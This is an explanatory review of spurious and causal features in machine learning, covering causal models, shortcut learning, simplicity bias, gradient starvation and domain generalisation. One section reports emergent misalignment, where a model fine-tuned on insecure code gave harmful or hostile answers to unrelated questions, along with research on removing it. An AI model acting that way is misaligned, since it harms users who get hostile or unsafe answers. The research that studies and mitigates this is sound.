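# Spurious and causal features in machine learning, and whether interventional data or language can separate them

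## What makes a feature causal or spurious?

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the label (the answer the model should give) in the training data, but the correlation can change even if the label's meaning and causes stay the same. A causal feature is an input variable that is a cause of the quantity the model predicts. Standard training methods use both kinds of feature without distinguishing between them, so a model can score well on data that resemble its training data but fail on other data.

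*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on them can reach a low error by classifying the landscape instead of the animal, but it then misses a cow on a sandy beach. The rule "green means cow" is a shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) recounts a real case from radiology. A network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals had learned to find a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, which helped predict how common the disease was at each one.

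Researchers have tried to stop models from relying on such shortcuts by training them on data from many interventions or settings, and by telling them in ordinary language what causes what. Whether either approach can work depends on what distinguishes causal features from spurious ones, which is less settled than the cow example makes it seem.

### Seeing and setting

"Cause" is usually made precise with a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. The equations have a direction: Y ← X + noise describes how Y is produced from X, and solving it for X does not give a description of how X is produced. According to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012), the functions describe how the system behaves when someone intervenes on it, as well as how the observations relate.

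Interfering with a variable, or intervening on it, means setting its value or changing how it is generated from outside the system. This replaces the variable's equation and leaves all the others unchanged. Setting X to x is written do(X = x). *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) describes the contrast between observing a value and setting it as one between seeing and doing. P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among the cases where X happened to be x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the distribution of Y after somebody has set X to x, regardless of what would otherwise have determined X.

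Stork numbers correlate with human birth rates, and Schölkopf and colleagues grant that a decent predictor of births might well use them. But a government that wanted to raise the birth rate by breeding more storks would need to know P(births | do(storks)), which cannot be inferred from the correlation.

### Four routes to a correlation

A feature can correlate with a label because it causes the label. For example, if someone uses the text of a product review to predict how many "helpful" votes it will get, the text is a causal feature because voters read it before they vote.

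A feature can also correlate with the label because it is an effect of the label. When a model predicts a film reviewer's star rating from the review, for example, the reviewer's opinion came first and produced the wording. Effects are often very good predictors, as a fever is of an infection, so following the advice to use only causes can make a model less accurate.

The other two routes involve no causal path between feature and label in either direction. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with reviews. The first is confounding, where a common cause of two variables makes them correlate. If book buyers write more cheerful reviews than clothes buyers and also mark more reviews as helpful, cheerfulness will predict helpful votes even if no voter cares about tone. The second is selection, where the way the sample was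 collected creates the correlation. Suppose a training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Genre will then predict the score within the data set, even if horror films are no better than romantic comedies overall.

Chance can also produce a correlation in a small sample. Bell and Wang give the example of a correlation between the phase of the moon and air pollution that disappears in a fresh sample. More data removes chance correlations but not those that arise in the other ways.

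### A worked example

Three variables are enough to show why training goes for the wrong feature. Let

- X1 have mean 0 and variance 1,
- Y = X1 + N, where the noise N has variance 1,
- X2 = Y + M, where the noise M has variance s².

All the noise is Gaussian and independent. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. For example, X1 could be the setting on a heater, Y the temperature of the room and X2 the reading on a thermometer, with s² measuring how noisy the thermometer is. s² differs from place to place. The chain comes from Arjovsky and colleagues. Their first version varies the noise in X1 and Y, but one variant of their simulations, like this example, holds the noise in Y at 1 and varies the noise in X2.

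Observing X2 and setting X2 lead to different predictions for Y. With s² = 0.25, someone who observes X2 = 3 should expect Y to be about 2.67, because the covariance of X2 and Y is 2 and the variance of X2 is 2.25. Someone who sets X2 to 3 should expect Y to stay at 0, just as holding a match to the thermometer does not warm the room. Setting X1 to 3, however, changes the expected value of Y to 3.

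What is the best prediction of Y from both features? Given X1, the value of Y scatters around X1 with variance 1. The reading X2 is a second, independent estimate of Y, with error variance s². The optimal way to combine two such estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, here 1 and 1/s², and divide by the sum of the weights:

prediction = (s²·X1 + X2) / (1 + s²)

The expected squared error of this rule is s²/(1 + s²). In a place with good thermometers, where s² = 0.25, the weights are 0.2 on X1 and 0.8 on X2, and the error is 0.20. A rule that uses X1 alone has an error of 1.00. Data from this place alone therefore provide no basis for preferring the cause. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a related, more general result that relying on a spurious correlation can lower the test loss when the test data come from the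 training distribution.

The rule's error changes when we apply it in a setting with a different s. For any weights a on X1 and b on X2 that add up to 1, the prediction misses Y by aN − bM, so its expected squared error is a² + b²s². The first term is the same in every setting, but the second grows with s², and it grows quickly when b = 0.8.

| Where the rule is used | Best weights there (X1, X2) | Error with those weights | Error with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Error with X1 alone |
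|---|---|---|---|---|
| s² = 0.25 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| s² = 4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.80 | 2.60 | 1.00 |

At s² = 4, the old weights give an error of 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.60, while X1 alone stays at 1.00. The room and the heater are unchanged, but the thermometers have become less accurate. The old weights do worse than X1 alone whenever s² is above 1.5, and how often real domains differ by that much is an empirical question. X2 is still useful at s² = 4, because someone who knew the new value of s² could give X2 a weight of 0.2 and do better than with X1 alone. The increase in error above 1.00 therefore comes from using the old weight in the new domain.

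Even larger errors are possible because Arjovsky and colleagues allow interventions that replace the equation for X2 altogether, for example by setting X2 to one million. The rule with weight 0.8 on X2 is then off by roughly 800,000, and any nonzero weight on X2 can produce an arbitrarily large error.

### When the data change

Each place in the example is an environment, a set of conditions under which data are collected, with its own distribution. Environments might also be hospitals, years, countries or experimental treatments. An environment label records which environment a data point came from, but data sets often lack these labels. Arjovsky and colleagues cite the NIST handwritten digits, which were collected from different writers under different conditions. The popular MNIST version shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes. This discarded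 the information about what stays stable from one writer to the next.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss on the pooled training data. Its guarantees rely on future data coming from the same distribution. Data from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution. In the example, all data measured at s² = 4 are out-of-distribution for a model trained at s² = 0.25. A relation between features and label is invariant if it is the same in every environment considered. Predicting Y from X1 alone uses an invariant relation, since the best coefficient is 1 in every environment.

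Distributions can change in two ways that call for different responses. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but P(Y | X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark for models that work on graphs, creates concept shift by colouring handwritten digits and varying how strongly the colour correlates with the label across data splits. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" more broadly, for any change in P(X), and reserves "pure covariate drift" for cases where P(Y | X) stays the same.

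In the heater example, a change in the variance of X1 is a covariate shift. If people adjust the dial more, the best prediction formula stays the same because it does not include the variance of X1. A change in s² is a concept shift for a model that uses X1 and X2, but no shift for a model that uses only X1. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on the features a model uses, and this is much of the case for using causal features.

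Schölkopf and colleagues argue that when the inputs are causes and the label is their effect, P(Y | X) describes a mechanism of nature, and there is no reason to expect a mechanism to change merely because the distribution of its inputs does. The natural expectation is then covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. They also warn that even when the features are causal and P(Y | X) stays the same, a model fitted to finite data may favour a simple function that is accurate where the training inputs were dense but wrong where the new inputs lie.

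### Causal features and core features

X1 is a cause of Y because the equations make it one. Is the shape of a bird a cause of the label "bird"?

Schölkopf and colleagues describe recognising handwritten digits as anticausal prediction, which means inferring a cause from its effect. A person intends to write a 7 and that intention produces the image, so the label causes the pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues present the opposite view in an imaginary dialogue between two graduate students. One student objects that the labels in most image data sets are annotations. A person looked at the picture and wrote down a word, so the pixels caused the label. Both accounts can be right, because tasks that use the same images can have different targets and run in opposite causal directions. A radiologist's reading of an X-ray, for example, is an effect of the image, while the result of a biopsy on the same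 patient is not.

The term "core feature" avoids this puzzle. A core feature is the feature that defines the label by the design of the task, whether or not it causes the label. In Waterbirds, an image data set by Sagawa and colleagues for telling water birds from land birds, the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. Writers on image models often say "causal feature" when they can only mean "core feature". This is mostly harmless, but it can make a result about birds and backgrounds seem to be backed by a theorem about causes that may not apply.

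Which features count as core also depends on decisions people made about the task. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of a person holding up a fish they caught. It comes from ImageNet, a large image collection, and is labeled "tench", a kind of fish. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include "tench" but not "angler", so the fish counts as the object and the angler as a distraction. If the classes included "angler" instead of "tench", these roles would be reversed for the same photograph.

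The direction of causation also affects how to train a predictor to ignore some property Z. Veitch and colleagues study predictors whose output stays the same when an intervention on Z changes the input, and derive the conditions these predictors must meet in ordinary data. If the label causes the text, as a star rating does, the predictions must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. If the text causes the label and a confounder links the label to Z, the predictions must be independent of Z across all examples. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so a training penalty built for one causal structure can fail, or discard useful information, under the other.

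### The dispute over the word "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if there is no causal link between the two variables, but machine learning researchers rarely use the term that way. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found that 12 (4 per cent) used a causal sense. Papers more often called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise (44 per cent), is irrelevant to the task (36 per cent), does harm (28 per cent) or is one a human would not use (18 per cent). The categories overlap because a paper can use more than one sense.

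These senses of "spurious" can classify the same correlation differently. The moon drives the tides and also lights the night, so the brightness of the night predicts the tidal range without affecting it. That correlation is spurious by the statistician's definition but, as Bell and Wang note, still useful for prediction. Saying that a correlation "fails to generalise" is meaningful only if we specify which distributions matter, because any correlation breaks under some imaginable distribution.

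In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single simple feature, such as a word, and the label is spurious. With two labels, each should be equally likely given any single word. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word is correlated with praise, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and gets the sentiment from how the words combine. The paper concedes that the cue is useful for building an accurate classifier, but treats it as misleading when the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

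They also model how such cues enter a data set. Suppose a person collecting examples draws from a balanced source, but throws out each negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again. The share of positive labels among the examples with that word then becomes 1/(2 − r), which is 50 per cent at r = 0 and about 67 per cent at r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change this share, but it makes the skew easier to detect. With two labels and a cut-off of five standard errors, a word that occurs 100 times counts as an artifact only if at least 75 per cent of its examples have the same label, while 52.5 per cent is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times.

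This kind of test flagged a very large number of words, including common ones such as "for" and "there", in SNLI, a data set in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gardner and colleagues then fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher when the word had a strong statistical link to that label than when the link was weak. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the figures may not apply to whole sentences.

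Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this groups together features that differ. In a data set whose reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" correlate with a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

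He makes the point precise with a toy grammar in which the sentiment of a sentence depends on its verb phrase and adjective, not on the food. If reviews praise pizza and criticise sushi 80 per cent of the time, the food predicts the sentiment but doesn't cause it, since swapping one food for the other leaves the sentiment unchanged. A word can also affect the sentiment without being correlated with it. If half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use a negated verb, "delicious" appears equally often in praise ("was delicious") and in complaints ("wasn't delicious"), so on its own it carries no information about the label. Yet changing it to "disappointing" flips the sentiment every time. A word can therefore pass Gardner's test and still be a cause of the label. Few real data sets would have the exact balance needed to pass, so failing the test is weak evidence of a problem.

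Eisenstein better explains which correlations will break, but Gardner and colleagues are still partly right. A causal feature can have an unstable correlation with the label if the model treats it separately from the features it interacts with. The word "amazing" does affect sentiment, but the strength of its correlation with sentiment depends on how rarely reviewers negate it, which can vary between sources of text. A model that counts the word and ignores its neighbours will perform worse when negation becomes more common.

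The causal test requires a causal model, and there is no ready-made one for language. Eisenstein calls even the direction of causation between text and label "somewhat vexed", since the writer may have had the label in mind or the annotator may have derived it from the text. Neither test justifies treating "wasn't" as a more suspicious cue than "delicious", although suspicion of negation words did much to start this line of research. He concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the analyst to judge which dependences are spurious in each application.

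## Why do trained models rely on spurious features?

A model can rely on a spurious feature for two reasons. The feature may carry information that the core feature lacks, so using it lowers the training loss. Or the core feature may be enough on its own, but the network uses the spurious one anyway because of how it learns. A better learning process won't help in the first case, because the training objective itself rewards using the spurious feature.

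### When the shortcut lowers the loss

The thermometer in the heater example lowered the loss. A spurious feature lowers the loss whenever it helps predict the label even when the core feature is already known. If fog hides half of an animal, green pasture is real evidence that the animal is a cow, and a classifier that ignores the pasture will make more mistakes on photographs from the same source as the training set.

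Bombari and Mondelli measure this reliance by giving a trained model the background of one picture with an unrelated object, then calculating how strongly the model's output covaries with the label of the picture's original object. They prove that reliance measured this way can lower the test loss.

Colored MNIST, a test devised by Arjovsky and colleagues, has the same property by design. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that identified every digit correctly would score only 75 per cent. Each digit is also coloured red or green. The colour agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in one training environment and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test environment. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, report that ordinary training reached 91.1 per cent accuracy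 on the training data and 23.7 per cent on the test data. This failure can be explained without a theory of neural networks, because colour predicted the training labels better than the digits did.

Pezeshki and colleagues retell a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can reach zero training loss by learning to play chess or by learning to find the arrows. Nothing in the book favours either solution, but in practice the network learns to find the arrows.

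### A preference for simple features

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity. They define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. In their simple feature, one class has values above 0.1 and the other below −0.1, so a single cut separates them. In a complex feature, the classes alternate in five bands along the axis, so separating them takes four cuts.

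Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by scrambling a feature's values across examples, so that it had no connection to the label. When the data had one simple feature and 249 complex ones, scrambling all the complex features made no difference to how well the network separated the classes, but scrambling the simple one reduced it to guessing. When they removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same amount of data reached 100 per cent accuracy, which shows that they were able to learn the complex features.

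The same thing happened with images. In one data set, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, and zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks learned to classify the images by the digit and ignored the photograph. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when given only the photographs.

When a simple feature predicts the label perfectly, a network gains no accuracy by using complex features instead. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple feature noisy, so that it allowed only 95 per cent accuracy while each complex feature still allowed 100. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95 per cent on new data, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. This is hard to explain by the information in the features, because using the simple feature lowered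 accuracy even on the training distribution. Training accuracy was above 98 per cent, which suggests that the networks fitted many of the examples the simple feature misclassified one by one, without learning a complex feature that would have classified them all correctly.

To apply this to grass and cows, we also have to assume that spurious features tend to be simpler than core features. Shah and colleagues call this a hypothesis. It is plausible for colours and single words, but there is no agreed way to count the "pieces" in the shape of a cow. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They give a definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

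### How one feature starves the others

Why does training stop at the simple feature instead of adding the complex one later? Part of the answer lies in the loss function. Each training example pushes the network's weights in the direction that would reduce its own loss, and the push is proportional to the slope of the loss. For two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss on an example is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

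where m is the network's score in favour of the correct label. The size of the slope is 1/(1 + e^m). This is 0.5 when the network is undecided (m = 0) and about 0.007 when it is confident and right (m = 5), so the push is then some 75 times weaker.

Suppose a network learns to recognize grass before it learns the shape of a cow. The score m soon becomes large for every picture of a cow on grass, so those pictures then provide almost no gradient for learning the cow's shape.

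*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way the most frequent features in a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. In Pezeshki and colleagues' formal definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the two are coupled, meaning that they occur together in some examples. The proof assumes two classes and a small coupling, and it treats the network as a linear function of its weights, an approximation that holds for very wide networks.

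In one experiment, two crescent-shaped clouds of points lie close together in a plane, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. If the clouds are moved apart just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual methods for reducing overfitting did not change this.

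If confident scores cut off the gradient, keeping the scores small should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tried this by replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores. On Colored MNIST, test accuracy rose from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent. The network had still learned the colours. On blank coloured images, its accuracy was 9.4 per cent, the same as the ordinary network's. But its colour-based predictions were less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour.

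This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. Accuracy on the training data fell from 91.1 to 70.0 per cent, because colour was the better predictor there and the penalty reduced the network's reliance on it. Pezeshki and colleagues also had access to the test environment when they chose the settings for every method in the comparison, which they acknowledge is not a valid assumption in general. They add that starvation can be useful, because ignoring the weaker features protects the network from overfitting if the dominant feature works equally well on new data.

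### Easy to extract or good at predicting

Simplicity and speed of learning are both related to how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. Hermann and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this property availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how well the feature predicts the label. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, the network relied on the noisy simple feature, which was more available but less predictive than the alternative.

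A feature can be partly available to a network before training begins. Shah and colleagues describe earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen, who found that training can increase a network's reliance on relevant features that are already partly decodable from an untrained network. A network's design therefore helps determine which shortcuts it will take. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped such failures, which researchers in different fields had described separately, under the name "shortcut learning".

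### A few exceptions and a large network

Most real data sets contain exceptions to the shortcut, such as a cow on a beach. Each exception is evidence against the shortcut, so one might expect a few to correct it.

Waterbirds is the usual data set for testing this. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. The images combine water birds and land birds with water and land backgrounds, which makes four groups. According to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), there are 4,795 training images, 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. The two mismatched groups, water birds on land and land birds on water, are rare in the training set, and the test set has a different balance. Researchers generate the images with a script and can change the backgrounds and the relative sizes of the groups, so they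 know exactly how strong the spurious correlation is.

Researchers calculate the accuracy for each group and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy, because the average can hide a failure. If 5 per cent of the test birds were mismatched and a model got all of them wrong, its average accuracy could still be 95 per cent.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the person's gender is the spurious feature. Blond men make up 0.85 per cent of the training data (1,387 of about 162,000 pictures).

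| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Penalty on large output scores | 91.6% | 83.2% |
| Training with group labels | 91.8% | 87.8% |

Models trained in the ordinary way still relied on the spurious feature, even with 1,387 exceptions in the training data. The penalty more than doubled worst-group accuracy without using group labels, but it required tuning four separate settings.

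Making a network larger can increase its reliance on spurious features. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) made networks much larger than they needed to be to fit all the training data. Average accuracy improved, but the error on minority groups could go up. The effect depended on how far the majority outnumbered the minority and how noisy the spurious feature was. Their theoretical explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising fewer examples.

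Suppose the background matches the bird in 950 of 1,000 training pictures, and the bird is too blurred or hidden to classify correctly in 100. To fit the training set, a network that relies on the background has to memorise only 50 pictures, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise 100. But memorising one picture of a duck in a forest doesn't help the network classify another duck in a forest, so a network that relies on the background fails on new pictures where the background doesn't match the bird.

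If we keep all 50 mismatched pictures and only 50 of the matched ones, the background is right for half of the 100 pictures. A model that relies on the background must then memorise the other 50, while one that relies on the bird must memorise only about 10. Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding majority examples in this way produced low minority error in large networks, but that the standard approach of giving minority examples more weight did not. Weighting plausibly failed because the weight multiplies the training error, which soon falls to almost zero in a large network.

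The remedy discards most of the data, which is a drawback when training large networks. Bombari and Mondelli describe the result as a finding about training that reweights minority groups, which is a narrower claim than "bigger models are more biased".

### Learned but underused

A network that misclassifies a duck in a forest may never have learned to recognise ducks, or it may have learned to recognise them but given more weight to the trees. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) offers a way to distinguish these two cases.

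An image or text classifier has an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers to produce the answer. Last-layer retraining freezes the encoder and refits only the last layer, using data in which the groups are equally large. The new last layer can reweight the encoder's existing features but cannot create new ones. If worst-group accuracy rises sharply, the encoder must have contained useful information that the old last layer underused.

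In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent for BERT and from 55.7 to 72.1 per cent for RoBERTa. They used groups found by their own software. The method of Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1 per cent with hand-labelled groups.

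A success like this is no evidence about features that the encoder never learned. In a simplified version of their data, Shah and colleagues prove that the hidden units' weights on the complex feature barely move from their random starting values, so a new last layer would have little to use. BERT and RoBERTa were also pretrained on large amounts of text before being trained to detect toxicity, so the useful features may date from pretraining. The recovery is therefore poor evidence that a network trained from scratch on skewed data would learn the core feature.

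Last-layer retraining also failed on MNLI, a data set that, like SNLI, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Retraining BERT's last layer lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and did not make the model more robust. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to syntactic patterns spread over three classes, which the last layer cannot reweight when the encoder is frozen. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that last-layer retraining performed substantially worse on Colored MNIST when the make-up of the minority group changed between training and testing.

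### Which shortcuts language models use

Researchers can test which of two features a text classifier relies on by training it on data where the two always occur together. If all the code in a training set has Spanish wording and all the prose is English, the classifier can separate the two classes by language or by content. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code shows which feature it uses. Recent experiments applied this design to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, fine-tuning it on hundreds of pairs drawn from 37 features. Each feature could be given a single strength score, much like a chess rating, and the scores predicted which feature the model would rely on in 92 per cent of pairs left out of the calculation.

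The language of the passage and spelling with digits in place of letters were among the strongest features, while whether the passage contained lies was among the weakest. Strength depended on the training method as well as the text. The ranking changed considerably when the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal activations instead of fine-tuning the whole model. These results fit the idea of availability, but they show only which feature the model relies on, not why.

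Real training data rarely come with such a clean contrast, and a correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore tested suspected shortcuts by editing them out. One language model proposed surface patterns in MNLI, such as a negation in the second sentence, and wrote code to detect each one. Ten patterns remained after statistical checks. Another model then rewrote sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, the classifier had been relying on the pattern.

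BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on one of the strongest correlations, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". The odds of the associated label were ten times as high in examples with that pattern. The correlations alone would therefore not have shown which patterns each model relied on.

Better pretraining seems to remove some shortcuts but not others. RoBERTa did much better than BERT on a test in which word overlap is misleading, but after ordinary training it had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT on CivilComments.

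The edits are imperfect interventions. One person checked 100 of them and found that 94 kept the correct label, and a rewrite that removes one pattern can change other properties of the sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several patterns together, so they treat the measured effect as an upper limit for each one. They also found no reliance on individual sentiment words in film reviews, which they count as a success for the method. But any competent classifier should pass this test, because an edit that must preserve the sentiment will usually replace one sentiment word with another.

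Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested whether models that write out their reasoning base their answers on it. In one test they added a wrong suggestion to the question ("I think the answer is ..."), and in another they replaced the written reasoning with random steps. Ideally, the answer should depend on the reasoning and not on the suggestion. After the wrong suggestion, GPT-4's accuracy at adding nine-digit numbers fell from 99.8 to 82.6 per cent, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's fell only from 99.6 to 97.8 per cent.

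Across several mathematical and logical tasks, five ordinary language models showed the ideal pattern in 30 per cent of cases and five reasoning models in 63 per cent. Among the reasoning models, the two trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers reached 83 per cent, while the three trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output reached 50 per cent. This suggests that the training method matters, but only a few models were compared, and they also differ in other ways. The classification is also rough. Fu and colleagues count a model as reciting from memory or explaining after the fact if random reasoning steps don't change its answer, but a model that internally worked out the answer again would be classified the same way.

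### Shortcuts acquired in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised data set, can create spurious correlations that the original model did not have. The best-known case is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming.

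*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the broad misalignment of models fine-tuned on insecure code to confounding. Whoever assembled the data wanted code with deliberately hidden flaws. That intention produced both the insecure code and the impression of a malicious author in every example, so the model learned the two together. Consistent with this, Betley and colleagues had already found that the broad misalignment did not appear when they presented the same insecure code as teaching material.

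When a model is trained to write code with security flaws, the character of the code's author has a strong influence on what the model learns. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this happens because every example pushes the weights in the same direction on character, while the many kinds of security flaw push them in many directions. The model can also already write code, so it has less to learn from that part, and character should account for most of the change in the weights.

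They use this to remove the shortcut without naming it. They fine-tune the model once, find the dominant direction of change in each set of weights, discard that model, and fine-tune the original again while blocking changes in those directions. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, ordinary fine-tuning led to misaligned answers 59.1 per cent of the time, or 4.0 per cent once they excluded incoherent answers. Blocking those changes reduced both figures to zero, and the model kept 98 per cent of its performance on the coding task.

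The method also had some success with text that was not written for the experiment. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on financial advice from Reddit, selected so that 70 per cent of the posts leaned politically right. The probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.34 to 0.47, and blocking the spurious direction reduced it to 0.40. But GPT-4o, scoring the quality of the financial advice from 0 to 5, gave it 1.69 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with blocking, so neither version had learned to give better advice. The method also depends on the spurious direction dominating the change in the weights. If the task dominates instead, blocking the main direction would remove part of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so they advise inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it.

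## Do causal features predict better in new domains?

A predictor built on the direct causes of the label has the smallest worst-case error if interventions on the inputs can be arbitrarily strong and the way the label depends on its causes stays the same. It is not necessarily the most accurate predictor in the new domains found in practice. On 16 real tasks, models restricted to causal features were never more accurate in new domains than models without that restriction.

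### The worst-case guarantee

In the heater example, take any rule that predicts Y as a·X1 + b·X2. If somebody sets X1 to c and X2 to d, then Y = c + N, and the rule's expected squared error is

1 + (c(1 − a) − b·d)²

The 1 is the variance of N, which is the same for every rule. When a = 1 and b = 0, the rule uses only X1, the other term is zero, and the worst-case error is 1. For any other a and b, some choice of c and d makes the error as large as we like.

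Among all predictors, the one that uses the label's true causal mechanism minimises the largest expected loss over all interventions do(X = x). Nastl and Hardt (2024) state this general result in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* and credit it to Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, uses it to formulate causality itself as the solution to a risk-minimisation problem. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) proves a related result, that if a set of features has an invariant relation to the label, predicting from that set is optimal when an adversary chooses the new domain. The direct causes form such a set if the domains differ only by interventions on variables other than the label.

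These results need strong assumptions. The recorded features must include all the direct causes of the label, and nobody may intervene on the label or change how its causes determine it. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, add that the training domains must together cover every value the causal factors can take. They cite earlier work showing that without this coverage, generalisation is impossible even in a simple linear setting.

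Hidden common causes are a further complication. Suppose that people turn the heater up when they are at home and also warm the room with their bodies. Let the dial setting be X1 = H + E and the room temperature be Y = X1 + H + N, where H is the number of people at home, scaled to have variance 1, and E is everything else that affects the dial, with variance v. One extra unit on the dial still warms the room by 1, but the best coefficient for predicting Y from X1 is 1 + 1/(1 + v), which is 1.5 where v = 1 and 1.1 where v = 9. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) shows which kinds of invariance still hold in linear models of this sort. The true causal coefficient keeps the same average error in every environment as long as nobody intervenes on Y, but it no longer fits best, so ordinary regression on the causes alone would miss it.

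Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee only limits how large the error can be. Another rule may have a much lower error in a given new domain.

### How large a shift has to be

The rule with weights 0.2 and 0.8 has an error of 0.04 + 0.64s², where s² is the variance of the thermometer's noise. The causal rule, which uses X1 alone, has an error of 1. It predicts better only when the noise variance exceeds 1.5, six times its original value of 0.25.

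More generally, a rule fitted where s² = t loses its advantage at s² = 1 + 2t. If the training thermometers were almost perfect, this crossover would be close to 1, where the thermometer and the dial are equally noisy estimates of the temperature. The crossover is higher when the training thermometers are noisier, because the fitted rule gives them less weight.

Suppose we use the old rule in four places, with s² equal to 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 4. Its errors are 0.20, 0.36, 0.68 and 2.60, which average 0.96. This average is still slightly better than that of X1 alone, but someone who needs to avoid a large error in any one place should use X1.

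A constant bias harms prediction sooner. If every thermometer in a new place reads k degrees too high, the error of the old rule rises from 0.20 to 0.20 + 0.64k². X1 alone predicts better once k exceeds about 1.12, roughly three quarters of the standard deviation of the readings in the training data.

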